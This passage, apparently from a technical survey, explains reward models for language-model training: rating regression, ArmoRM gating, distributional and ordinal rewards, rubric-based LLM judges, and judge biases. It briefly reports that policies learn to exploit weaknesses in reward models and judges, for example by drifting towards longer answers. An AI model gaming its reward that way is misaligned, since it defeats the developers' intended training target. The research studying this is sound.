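where $s_i$ is the grade for attribute $i$ and $\hat s_i$ is the prediction. If the model predicts 3.2 for a response with a helpfulness grade of 4, that attribute adds 0.64 to the loss. A prediction of 4.8 adds just as much, so training pulls each score towards a particular value. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such target.

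When similar responses have different grades, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average grade. For example, grades of 4, 4 and 1 give a score of 3.

The five attributes don't contribute equally to the loss. A model that always predicted the average grade for an attribute would have an error equal to the variance of that attribute's grades. In HelpSteer2 the variance is about 1.6 for helpfulness and for correctness, but only 0.4 to 0.6 for each of the other attributes. Helpfulness and correctness therefore account for about two thirds of the error that training can remove.

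### Turning several grades into one reward

Ranking responses or training a policy requires a single number, and the simplest way to get one is a weighted sum. Wang, Dong and colleagues used

$$R=0.65\times\text{helpfulness}+0.8\times\text{correctness}+0.45\times\text{coherence}$$

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose these weights because they best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench, which makes that benchmark a weaker test of the combined score.

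The weights can decide which response gets the higher score. Suppose a user asks which houseplants are safe for cats. One response is a detailed guide that wrongly includes a toxic plant, and the other is a short, correct list.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed guide with an error | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.84 |
| Short, correct list | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6.61 |

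The list has the higher weighted sum, even though the guide scores higher on helpfulness. Such conflicts are uncommon in HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness grades have a correlation of 0.94.

This may be why using helpfulness alone works well. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one model on all five attributes and another only on helpfulness, both from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The helpfulness model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-attribute model 92.4%. The five-attribute model did better only in the hard chat category (85.5% against 84.2%). These results give little support to the earlier HelpSteer2 paper's argument that predicting verbosity separately helps a model avoid confusing length with quality.

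Another option is to let the weights depend on the prompt. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, but hardly at all for a mathematics problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and has 19 scalar heads trained on ratings from eight datasets. The datasets used different scales, so the team converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. They kept similar attributes separate because HelpSteer's human raters had followed different instructions from GPT-4, which rated the UltraFeedback responses. Each response had only some of the 19 ratings, and the loss ignored the missing ones.

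A small network called the gate reads the language model's representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, which are never negative and sum to one. The final score is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}\big),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight for attribute $i$ and $r_i$ is its predicted grade. The subtraction is there because most of the grades rise with verbosity. The team set each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted grade had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. For example, with $\lambda_i=0.3$, a long response with a grade of 0.80 and a verbosity of 0.9 drops to 0.53. A shorter one with a grade of 0.72 and a verbosity of 0.4 drops to 0.60 and overtakes it. The correction can also penalise a response whose extra length was useful.

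ArmoRM is a hybrid whose heads learn from ratings and whose gate learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss. Its language model, which was frozen during training, came from Dong and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model. ArmoRM averaged 90.8% on RewardBench's four main categories, compared with 84.7% for that model. The largest gains were in hard chat, from 65.1% to 76.8%, and in reasoning, from 86.4% to 97.3%. But the heads and gate also learned from additional data, including code and mathematics, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the ratings or the gate.

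People may also want different weights. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 attributes to define a range of preference targets and tests how well models can follow each one.

### Strict and lenient raters

Squared error treats every grade as a reading from the same instrument, but some raters are stricter than others. Suppose two raters both think response A is better than response B:

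| Rater | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 |
| Lenient | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a strict rater would give response A a 3 and response B a 2, while a lenient rater would give A a 4 and B a 3. If the strict rater grades only A and the lenient rater grades only B, both responses get a 3 and appear tied. If they swap, A gets a 4 and B a 2, which is twice the gap either rater would give. Either rater would have chosen A in a direct comparison.

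For HelpSteer2, each rater graded both responses to a prompt, one after the other, so a strict rater lowers both grades and the gap between them remains. Strictness still affects comparisons between prompts, although averaging several raters reduces this effect. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard deviation of the average across three independent raters is 0.35.

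Even so, the raters often disagreed at first. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4-point gap counts 16 times as much as a 1-point gap. Agreement on helpfulness started at 0.47. Clearer guidelines, extra checks and the removal of unreliable raters raised it to 0.71. Dropping prompts on which raters still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness raised it to 0.79, but agreement on coherence and complexity reached only 0.43.

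The filtering removed about half of all annotations. The researchers acknowledge that raters can disagree because of personal preference as well as mistakes. The final agreement figure therefore partly reflects the removal of conflicting ratings, and a model trained on these grades learns little about responses that people rate differently.

A five-point scale also produces ties because it is coarse. In about 27% of HelpSteer2 pairs, both responses have the same helpfulness grade. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that when raters compared the responses directly, they consistently preferred one in 45.5% of these tied pairs.

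### Equal steps and equal standards

Averaging grades assumes that the steps between them are equal. A response with grades of 0 and 4 gets the same average as one with two grades of 2, which is reasonable only if moving from 0 to 2 is worth as much as moving from 2 to 4. If going from a useless answer to a mediocre one matters more than going from a mediocre answer to a perfect one, the average overrates the response graded 0 and 4.

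Ordinal regression uses only the order of the grades and learns the spacing between them from data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies it to comparisons with levels such as "slightly better" and "much better". The model learns thresholds that divide the gaps between two scores into ranges, one for each level. For example, "slightly better" might cover gaps from 0.3 to 1.0, and "better" might cover gaps from 1.0 to 3.0. By contrast, the margin losses described earlier require the developer to choose a number for each level.

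Ratings must also mean the same thing for different prompts. A rater who expects less from answers to difficult questions may give a 3 to both a flawed proof and a nearly perfect wedding toast. A regression model trained on these ratings learns the rater's standard, so its scores would make the two answers look equally good.

### What a fixed scale allows

When raters apply the scale consistently, each score has a meaning of its own. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness grade of 0 means not helpful, 3 means mostly helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. A regression model's predictions usually stay between 0 and 4, although a linear head can output values outside that range. In contrast, the final Bradley-Terry model from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues scored RewardBench responses between −33.5 and 2.7, and those scores mean little unless they are compared with the score of another response to the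 same prompt.

A fixed scale is useful for filtering training data. Suppose a developer samples ten responses to each prompt and wants to keep the good ones. A regression model lets the developer keep every response that scores at least 3, which may be eight responses to one prompt and none to another. A Bradley-Terry model can only identify the best of the ten, even if all ten are bad.

Combining attributes into one score can weaken this advantage. ArmoRM's gate weights the attributes differently for each prompt, so a score of 0.6 may mostly reflect safety for one prompt and correctness for another.

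The scale of the scores also differs between models. *reward-lens* (2026) found that the scores of paired responses differed on average by 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and by 4 to 10 for Skywork-Reward, a Bradley-Terry model. In policy training with β at 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the better response by 1.6, while a gap of 5 multiplies them by $e^{50}$. A developer who replaces one model with the other therefore has to rescale the reward or change β. Wang, Dong and colleagues standardised their reward before running PPO by subtracting its average over the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by its standard deviation.

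### Predicting a range of grades

An average rating doesn't show how much raters disagree. If half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, a perfect regression model predicts 2, the same score it predicts for a response that everyone rates 2. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) replaces the average with a set of quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall.

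To learn the quantile for a share $\tau$, the model minimises

$$\ell_\tau(s,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(s-q) & \text{if } s\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-s) & \text{if } s<q,\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the actual grade and $q$ is the prediction. For $\tau=0.9$, predicting one point too low costs 0.9 and predicting one point too high costs 0.1. The loss is lowest when about 90% of grades fall below the prediction. For the divisive response, the low quantiles would be near 0 and the high ones near 4, while for the mediocre response they would all be near 2.

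Dorka's model follows ArmoRM's design, with a frozen language model, linear layers for each attribute and a gate trained on comparisons. The gate takes a weighted average of the attributes at each quantile. This preserves disagreement about a single attribute but can hide a conflict between two attributes. If everyone grades a response 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, equal weights make every quantile of the combined score 2. A wide range can also mean that the linear layers predicted the grades poorly, not that raters disagreed.

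When the model is reduced to its average score, it reaches 91.2% on RewardBench, only slightly above ArmoRM's 90.8%. The extra information matters more in policy training, where Dorka replaces the average with

$$U=\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

which gives low grades more influence. With λ at 1, the mediocre response has a utility of −0.14 and the divisive one −0.51, although both average 2. A policy trained on this utility produced fewer extremely bad responses than one trained on the average.

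### A distribution over grades, learned from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, obtains a distribution over grades without needing a grade for every response. Its model reads a prompt and one response, and the probabilities it assigns to the number tokens from 1 to 9 serve as the distribution. Training uses comparisons and maximises the probability that the chosen response's grade is higher:

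$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p(s\mid y_c)\sum_{t<s}p(t\mid y_r).$$

Suppose the chosen response has a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of an 8, while the rejected one has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 7. A 6 beats the rejected response's grade 60% of the time and an 8 always does, so the chosen response wins with probability 0.8. The reward is the expected grade, which is 7.0 for the chosen response and 5.8 for the rejected one. Using the most likely grade instead reduced accuracy by between 8.7% and 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

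The formula counts a tie as a loss for the chosen response. Two responses that are both certain to get a 7 each have zero probability of beating the other, so the two probabilities don't always add up to one, whereas in a Bradley-Terry model they do.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of a continuous version of this approach, in which each response's quality is a random number and the response with the higher draw is better. If the qualities follow Gumbel distributions (bell-like curves with a longer right tail) that differ only in position, the difference between two independent draws follows a logistic distribution. With the scale set to 1, this is the condition given earlier for the Bradley-Terry formula. The Bradley-Terry model lets only the centre of the distribution vary between responses, whereas the nine-grade model can also vary the width and shape, giving one response a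 single narrow peak and a different response two separate peaks. The nine-grade model doesn't strictly generalise the Bradley-Terry model, because Gumbel distributions have no upper or lower limit and the grades do.

Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks, so the extra flexibility improves accuracy modestly.

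Comparisons alone also don't determine what a grade of 7 means. To address this, the researchers label each response good, normal or bad and train the model towards grades of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on these three levels. It was 26.7% before training, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the quality labels. The labels hardly changed the 32-billion-parameter model's average across four benchmarks (74.2% without them and 73.9% with them), so they mainly made the grades easier to interpret.

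### From scalar heads to written grades

Regression models were among the most accurate reward models of 2024. The table gives their averages on RewardBench's four main categories.

| Model | Ratings used | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer (2023), one rater per response | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | eight datasets | 90.8% |
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | HelpSteer2 | 92.0% |
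| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | HelpSteer2, helpfulness only | 93.0% |

The first two rows have the same base model and training method, so the 22.7-point difference comes from the data. HelpSteer2 had more raters per response, stricter checks and responses from stronger models, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Nemotron-4 340B Reward led the benchmark in June 2024. By October, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had found that regression and the best Bradley-Terry variant performed about equally on matched data. Their top model, which scored 94.1%, was trained first as a regression model and then on comparisons.

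NVIDIA then moved away from predicting grades with scalar heads. *RLBFF* (2025) trains scalar reward models on comparisons from HelpSteer3 and on yes-or-no judgements of whether a response satisfies a stated principle. For chat training, the company now uses LLM judges, but these still learn from ratings. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and writes a helpfulness grade from 1 to 5 for each, plus a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Reinforcement learning trains it with the reward

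$$-10F-|\hat h_1-h_1|-|\hat h_2-h_2|-|\hat k-k|,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the human grades, $k$ is the human ranking score, and the hats mark the judge's predictions. The penalty is the absolute error rather than its square, which favours the median grade over the average. For grades of 4, 4 and 1, the best prediction is now 4 instead of 3.

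The policy's reward also comes from the written grades. The judge compares each response with two others, and the response's base reward is the average of its two grades. The ranking score is used only to break ties. If both responses in a comparison get a 4 and the ranking score is 3, which slightly favours the first, the grades become 4.5 and 3.5.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger 2026 model, NVIDIA found that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models. It therefore built the judge from Ultra itself and again trained it to predict two individual scores and a ranking. Developers can also give this judge principles. It then scores both responses on each principle before giving overall scores, and only the overall scores count towards the reward.

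## LLM judges, which turn a written verdict into a number

NVIDIA's judges are trained on human ratings, but a developer can also make a judge by prompting alone. The developer gives an off-the-shelf chat model the prompt, the response and instructions for judging, and the model writes a verdict. A program then has to turn the verdict into a number before a policy can learn from it.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

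The simplest instruction is to grade the response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to grade single responses from 1 to 10, then rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. If 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, a grade of 7 gives a reward of 0.67. Developers usually tell the judge to use a fixed format, such as a last line reading "Grade: 7", so that a program can find the number. If the judge doesn't follow the format, the developer has to query it again or use a default reward.

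A judge can instead choose the better of two responses. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, or both get 0.5 if they tie. Averaging a response's scores against several others gives its reward, which depends on the responses it is compared with, as a pairwise preference model's win rates do. The choice can also serve as a comparison label for DPO or a Bradley-Terry model.

If a trusted reference answer exists, the judge can grade the response against it. For a medical question, for example, the judge then only has to check whether the two texts agree, not answer the question itself. But a good response can lose marks because it takes a different approach from the reference.

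The last format is a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks. For the question about the blue sky, a rubric might require that the response mention the colours in sunlight, avoid equations and use words a ten-year-old knows. Criteria can be general or specific to one prompt.

### Expected grades and repeated samples

Reading only the grade that the judge writes throws away information. Suppose a judge gives the grades 1 to 5 these probabilities for a response:

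| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The most likely grade is 4. The expected grade multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results:

$$0.05\times1+0.10\times2+0.20\times3+0.40\times4+0.25\times5=3.7.$$

A second response with probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 also has 4 as its most likely grade, so the two responses tie on that measure, but its expected grade of 4.09 separates them. The nine-grade model described earlier lost accuracy because of such ties when its developers used the most likely grade.

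The method needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't expose. It also works less well when the judge writes a critique first. Once the judge has written that the response is good but slightly flawed, it may put almost all the probability on a score of 4. Most of the uncertainty then comes from which critique the judge writes.

Running the judge several times with some randomness and averaging the grades deals with both problems. In the example, a single sampled grade has a standard deviation of 1.1 around the expected 3.7. The average of four independent samples has a standard deviation of 0.55, and the average of sixteen has 0.28, so halving the noise takes four times the compute.

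The alternative is to remove the randomness by setting the sampling temperature to 0, so that the judge always picks its most probable next token. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A stable verdict is not necessarily more accurate. At temperature 0, a judge with the probabilities in the table would write 4 every time, and that score would not reflect the probability it gave to other scores.

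### Adding up a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues turn a rubric into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program computes

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps long rubrics from giving larger rewards than short ones. With a single criterion that a program can check, such as whether the final answer matches, the formula becomes the right-or-wrong reward used for mathematics and code.

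One of their rubrics covers a question about treating a patient's metabolic acidosis with sodium bicarbonate. The usual formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the imbalance too fast is dangerous. The table uses the experiment's weights to score two hypothetical responses. The first calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it, while the second recommends the partial dose and explains the danger but doesn't show the calculation.

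| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes | no |
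| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.51** | **0.49** |

The response that recommends five times the reference dose gets the higher reward. Every check is correct, but several minor merits can outweigh one serious error in a weighted sum.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and writes one grade from 1 to 10. It can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, though nobody can see exactly how it weighed the criteria. Implicit aggregation also requires fewer judgments: the rubrics in the experiment average 7.5 criteria, so scoring 16 responses to a prompt takes 16 grades, compared with about 120 separate checks with explicit aggregation.

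### What a judge assumes

A prompted judge scores responses against written criteria instead of learning a standard from people's choices, as a Bradley-Terry model does. Using the judge's verdict as a reward therefore assumes that the criteria capture what people prefer and that the judge applies them consistently.

Written criteria have an advantage when hidden context affects preferences. In the earlier example of college advice, comparisons didn't show how much a minority of students gained from reading about grants. A developer who knows about this benefit can describe it in the judge's instructions. But criteria also leave gaps. An instruction to prefer the more helpful response doesn't specify whether a worried patient needs reassurance or a list of risks, so the judge relies on its own training to decide.

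A prompted judge needs no new human comparisons, but earlier human judgements still shape it. Most chat models have been through preference training, so their verdicts reflect the choices of the raters and developers behind it. A team that uses such a judge adopts the values in those choices without seeing the labels they came from.

### From Constitutional AI to rubric rewards

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used an LLM judge's verdicts to help train a chatbot. The judge decided which of two responses was less harmful by applying a "constitution", a list of written principles. As Zhong and colleagues describe, the reward model then learned from both these AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

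In this design, the judge only labels data. A scalar reward model learns from the labels and scores responses during policy training. This takes much less compute than generating a verdict for each response. According to Wu, Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that RLAIF could perform about as well as RLHF. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback likewise learn GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

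Lee and colleagues also removed the scalar model and used an off-the-shelf language model to supply the reward during training. Zhong and colleagues point out that this avoids the mismatch between a scalar model's training data and the responses a later policy produces. A prompted judge does not depend on a fixed set of training comparisons that becomes outdated as the policy changes. It can still misjudge unfamiliar responses, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

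Rubrics entered policy training on a larger scale in 2025. They suit questions in medicine, law or science whose answers can't simply be marked right or wrong but aren't just a matter of taste either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes one project that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and found the combination better than either alone. Other researchers use rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer, since a check of only the final answer would give those solutions full marks.

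### An experiment with rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with plain grading by training the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each group had 16 responses, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge except in tests that compared judges.

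For the main runs, stronger models used reference answers to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with direct grading, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

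A smaller comparison separates the ingredients. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grade against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

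The best rubric beat direct grading by 12.0 points, but grading against a reference answer alone beat it by 7.8. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed grading against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points, which is too small to support that claim. Their full rubric scored 35.9% in these runs and 37.2% in another set with apparently the same settings, so differences of about a point mean little.

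Training on rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote itself, without reference answers, gave 32.7%, against 23.9% when the same model simply graded each response. This is the more convincing comparison because no stronger model or expert answer added information. Spelling out the criteria therefore seems to have made the judge's existing knowledge more useful. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 31.9%.

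The weights mattered less. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional gave 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write are too vague to help.

This method has some advantage on HealthBench, which also scores responses with rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was much smaller, but it shows that the policy learned more than how to satisfy checklists, because that benchmark only checks the chosen option.

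In a separate test, judges of several sizes scored answers that practitioners had approved and versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Rubrics improved accuracy at every size and helped the smallest judges most. When the researchers trained policies with different judges, the final scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 without them.

### Position bias

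In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark with human comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 80–85% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other (81–82%). But as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts, Zheng and colleagues also described the main biases of LLM judges, which favoured responses in a particular position, longer responses and their own responses.

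Norman and colleagues repeated the test in March and April 2026 with 21 judges. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose each position half the time. For some of the judges, the table gives the share of verdicts that went to the favoured position.

| Judge | Favoured position chosen |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% |
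| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.2% |

Stronger models usually, but not always, did better. The measure can also miss order effects that cancel out. If a judge chose the first response in both orders for 20% of pairs and the second in both orders for another 20%, it would get a perfect 50%, even though the order decided its verdict on 40% of pairs.

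A judge with little position bias on MT-Bench can still show a strong bias on other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which Haiku gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped. It picked the second response both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 inconsistent cases, split much more evenly between the two positions. Claude Opus 4.6, nearly neutral on MT-Bench, showed one of the clearest position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to tell a sound machine-learning study from a version with a planted flaw.

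LLM judges can also be inconsistent on long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), swapping the order of the two texts produced contradictory verdicts from GPT-5.2 on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset and from GPT-4o-mini on 78.7% in another. Small models can be as inconsistent on ordinary answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

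Averaging repeated samples with the responses in the same order doesn't fix position bias, because the same bias affects every sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the largest biases in Norman and colleagues' test, yet both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95. A developer who checked only whether each judge gave the same verdict on repeated runs would have rated both highly.

The standard remedy is to judge both orders, as with pairwise preference models. Norman and colleagues cite work in which this raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. When the two verdicts conflict, developers often record a tie. Ties don't train the policy to favour either response, so this can discard a large part of the data. In *WARP* (2026), which used five judges to compare generated answers, this procedure produced ties in 46% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 63–71% for DeepSeek V3.2.

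Some of the discarded verdicts are right for good reasons. *Tampered ML* examined cases in which a model identified the sound study in one order but not the other. When the model chose correctly, Claude Opus 4.6's explanation caught the planted flaw in 92.0% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did in 75.7%. The judges could find the flaw but didn't always look for it, so recording a tie often discards a correct diagnosis.

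Grading responses one at a time avoids the problem because there is no order to swap. But grades tend to be less stable than comparisons, according to Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*.

### Length bias

Length bias seems to have shrunk a great deal. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in two responses' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, so length explained at most about 0.01% of the variation in their verdicts. They contrast this with figures of 20–40% in work from 2023.

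This result comes from one benchmark and one set of instructions, with responses fixed in advance. A policy in training can produce responses far longer than any in the benchmark, and if the judge favours them even slightly, training will make them more common. A near-zero correlation between length and score in ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to optimise against.

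The usual remedy for length bias when comparing finished policies is a length-corrected win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred a policy's responses if both responses in each pair had been equally long. The correction can reverse a result, as it did for some policies trained with the General Preference Model. But it is applied after training, so it doesn't stop a policy from learning to write too much. Preventing that requires a length penalty in the reward or a criterion for concision in the rubric, and either can lower the score of a response whose extra detail was useful.

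### Style and self-preference

A judge that favours its own writing may be reacting to the style, the content or both. A judge that picks its own responses at a high rate isn't necessarily biased, because a strong model often does write the better answer.

Yang and colleagues isolated self-preference by comparing responses of nearly equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar and differed only in presentation and minor tips.

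The researchers then measured how often each judge picked its own answer from a pair of equal quality, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that excluded its own answers. This removes the judge's general preferences for a style and leaves its extra preference for its own work. They included only judges that identified the better answer at least 80% of the time when the quality gap was large, because a judge that guesses would look unbiased.

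A judge's capability was often unrelated to its self-preference, and some of the most capable judges showed a pronounced bias toward their own answers. The measurement depends on the two scoring models, whose grades for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, so some pairs labeled equal probably differed in quality.

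The paper's remedy is to have the judge compare the responses on separate dimensions before reaching an overall verdict. This requires only a new prompt, and it reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

Using a different model as the judge removes direct self-preference, but judges can also favour models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence of this even when judges follow rubrics. It also cites findings that judges favour models that behave like them and text to which they assign high probability. The judge should therefore come from a different developer than the policy, and a panel of unrelated judges is safer still. But a panel can only cancel biases that its members don't share. The five judges in *WARP* came from different companies, yet all of them favoured the answer shown first.

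On a leaderboard, self-preference can lead a judge to favour one model over another. In policy training, every response comes from the same policy, but the judge can still give higher rewards to the responses that most resemble its own writing. If it does, the policy will drift towards the judge's style over many updates.

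## Training LLM judges

A prompted judge's choices often differ from the labels a developer wants it to reproduce. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. It picked the preferred response 67.8% of the time after writing out its reasoning, while versions of the same model trained on UltraFeedback comparisons reached 73–74%. The gain was larger for short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), where training on pairs of stories raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge from 60.0% to 83.2%.

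As with UltraFeedback, the labels for the stories came from another language model, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Both gains therefore measure agreement with a model rather than with people.

### The probability of "Yes"

The simplest method trains the judge to answer a yes-or-no question. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) showed a model a maths problem and a solution, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". They trained it with the ordinary next-token loss to write "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

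This is closer to a scalar head than it looks. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal representation $h$ by a list of weights $u$ for that token, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}=\big\langle u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}},\;h\big\rangle.$$

The right-hand side has the same form as a scalar head, but its weights already distinguish "Yes" from "No" at the start of training, whereas a new scalar head usually begins with random weights.

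The results fit this analysis. Zhang and colleagues found that the "Yes" model did about as well as, or slightly better than, a scalar classifier trained on the same solutions. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about scalar heads also hold for "Yes" models, which don't share the implicit DPO reward's sensitivity to wording. They may avoid this sensitivity because the formula scores every response using the same two words, so a paraphrase doesn't compete with the original for probability.

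One advantage of keeping the output layer is that the model can still write. Zhang and colleagues mixed correct solutions into the training data, so the model learned to solve problems as well as check them. This improved its accuracy as a checker on every task they tried, although too many solutions made its checking worse. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends the method beyond mathematics by giving the judge a reference answer. It trains the judge without written explanations and uses the judge's confidence in its verdict as the reward for a policy.

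### Learning from critiques that reached the right choice

Training a judge to write a critique before its verdict requires example critiques, which people rarely write. Mahan and colleagues had the judge write a critique and a verdict for each training pair, then fine-tuned it on the outputs whose verdict matched the label. This procedure is called STaR, for "self-taught reasoner".

The fine-tuned judge was 67.4% accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, no better than before training. Raychev and colleagues got a similar result in 2026, when STaR raised their story judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 60.7%. One likely reason is that a judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing, so many poor critiques remain in the training data. Fine-tuning on the remaining critiques also teaches the model mostly to repeat what it already does.

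Mahan and colleagues reached a much higher accuracy, 73.9%, when they also used critiques that led to the wrong choice. They paired each of these with a critique that led to the right choice, and trained the judge with DPO to prefer the successful one.

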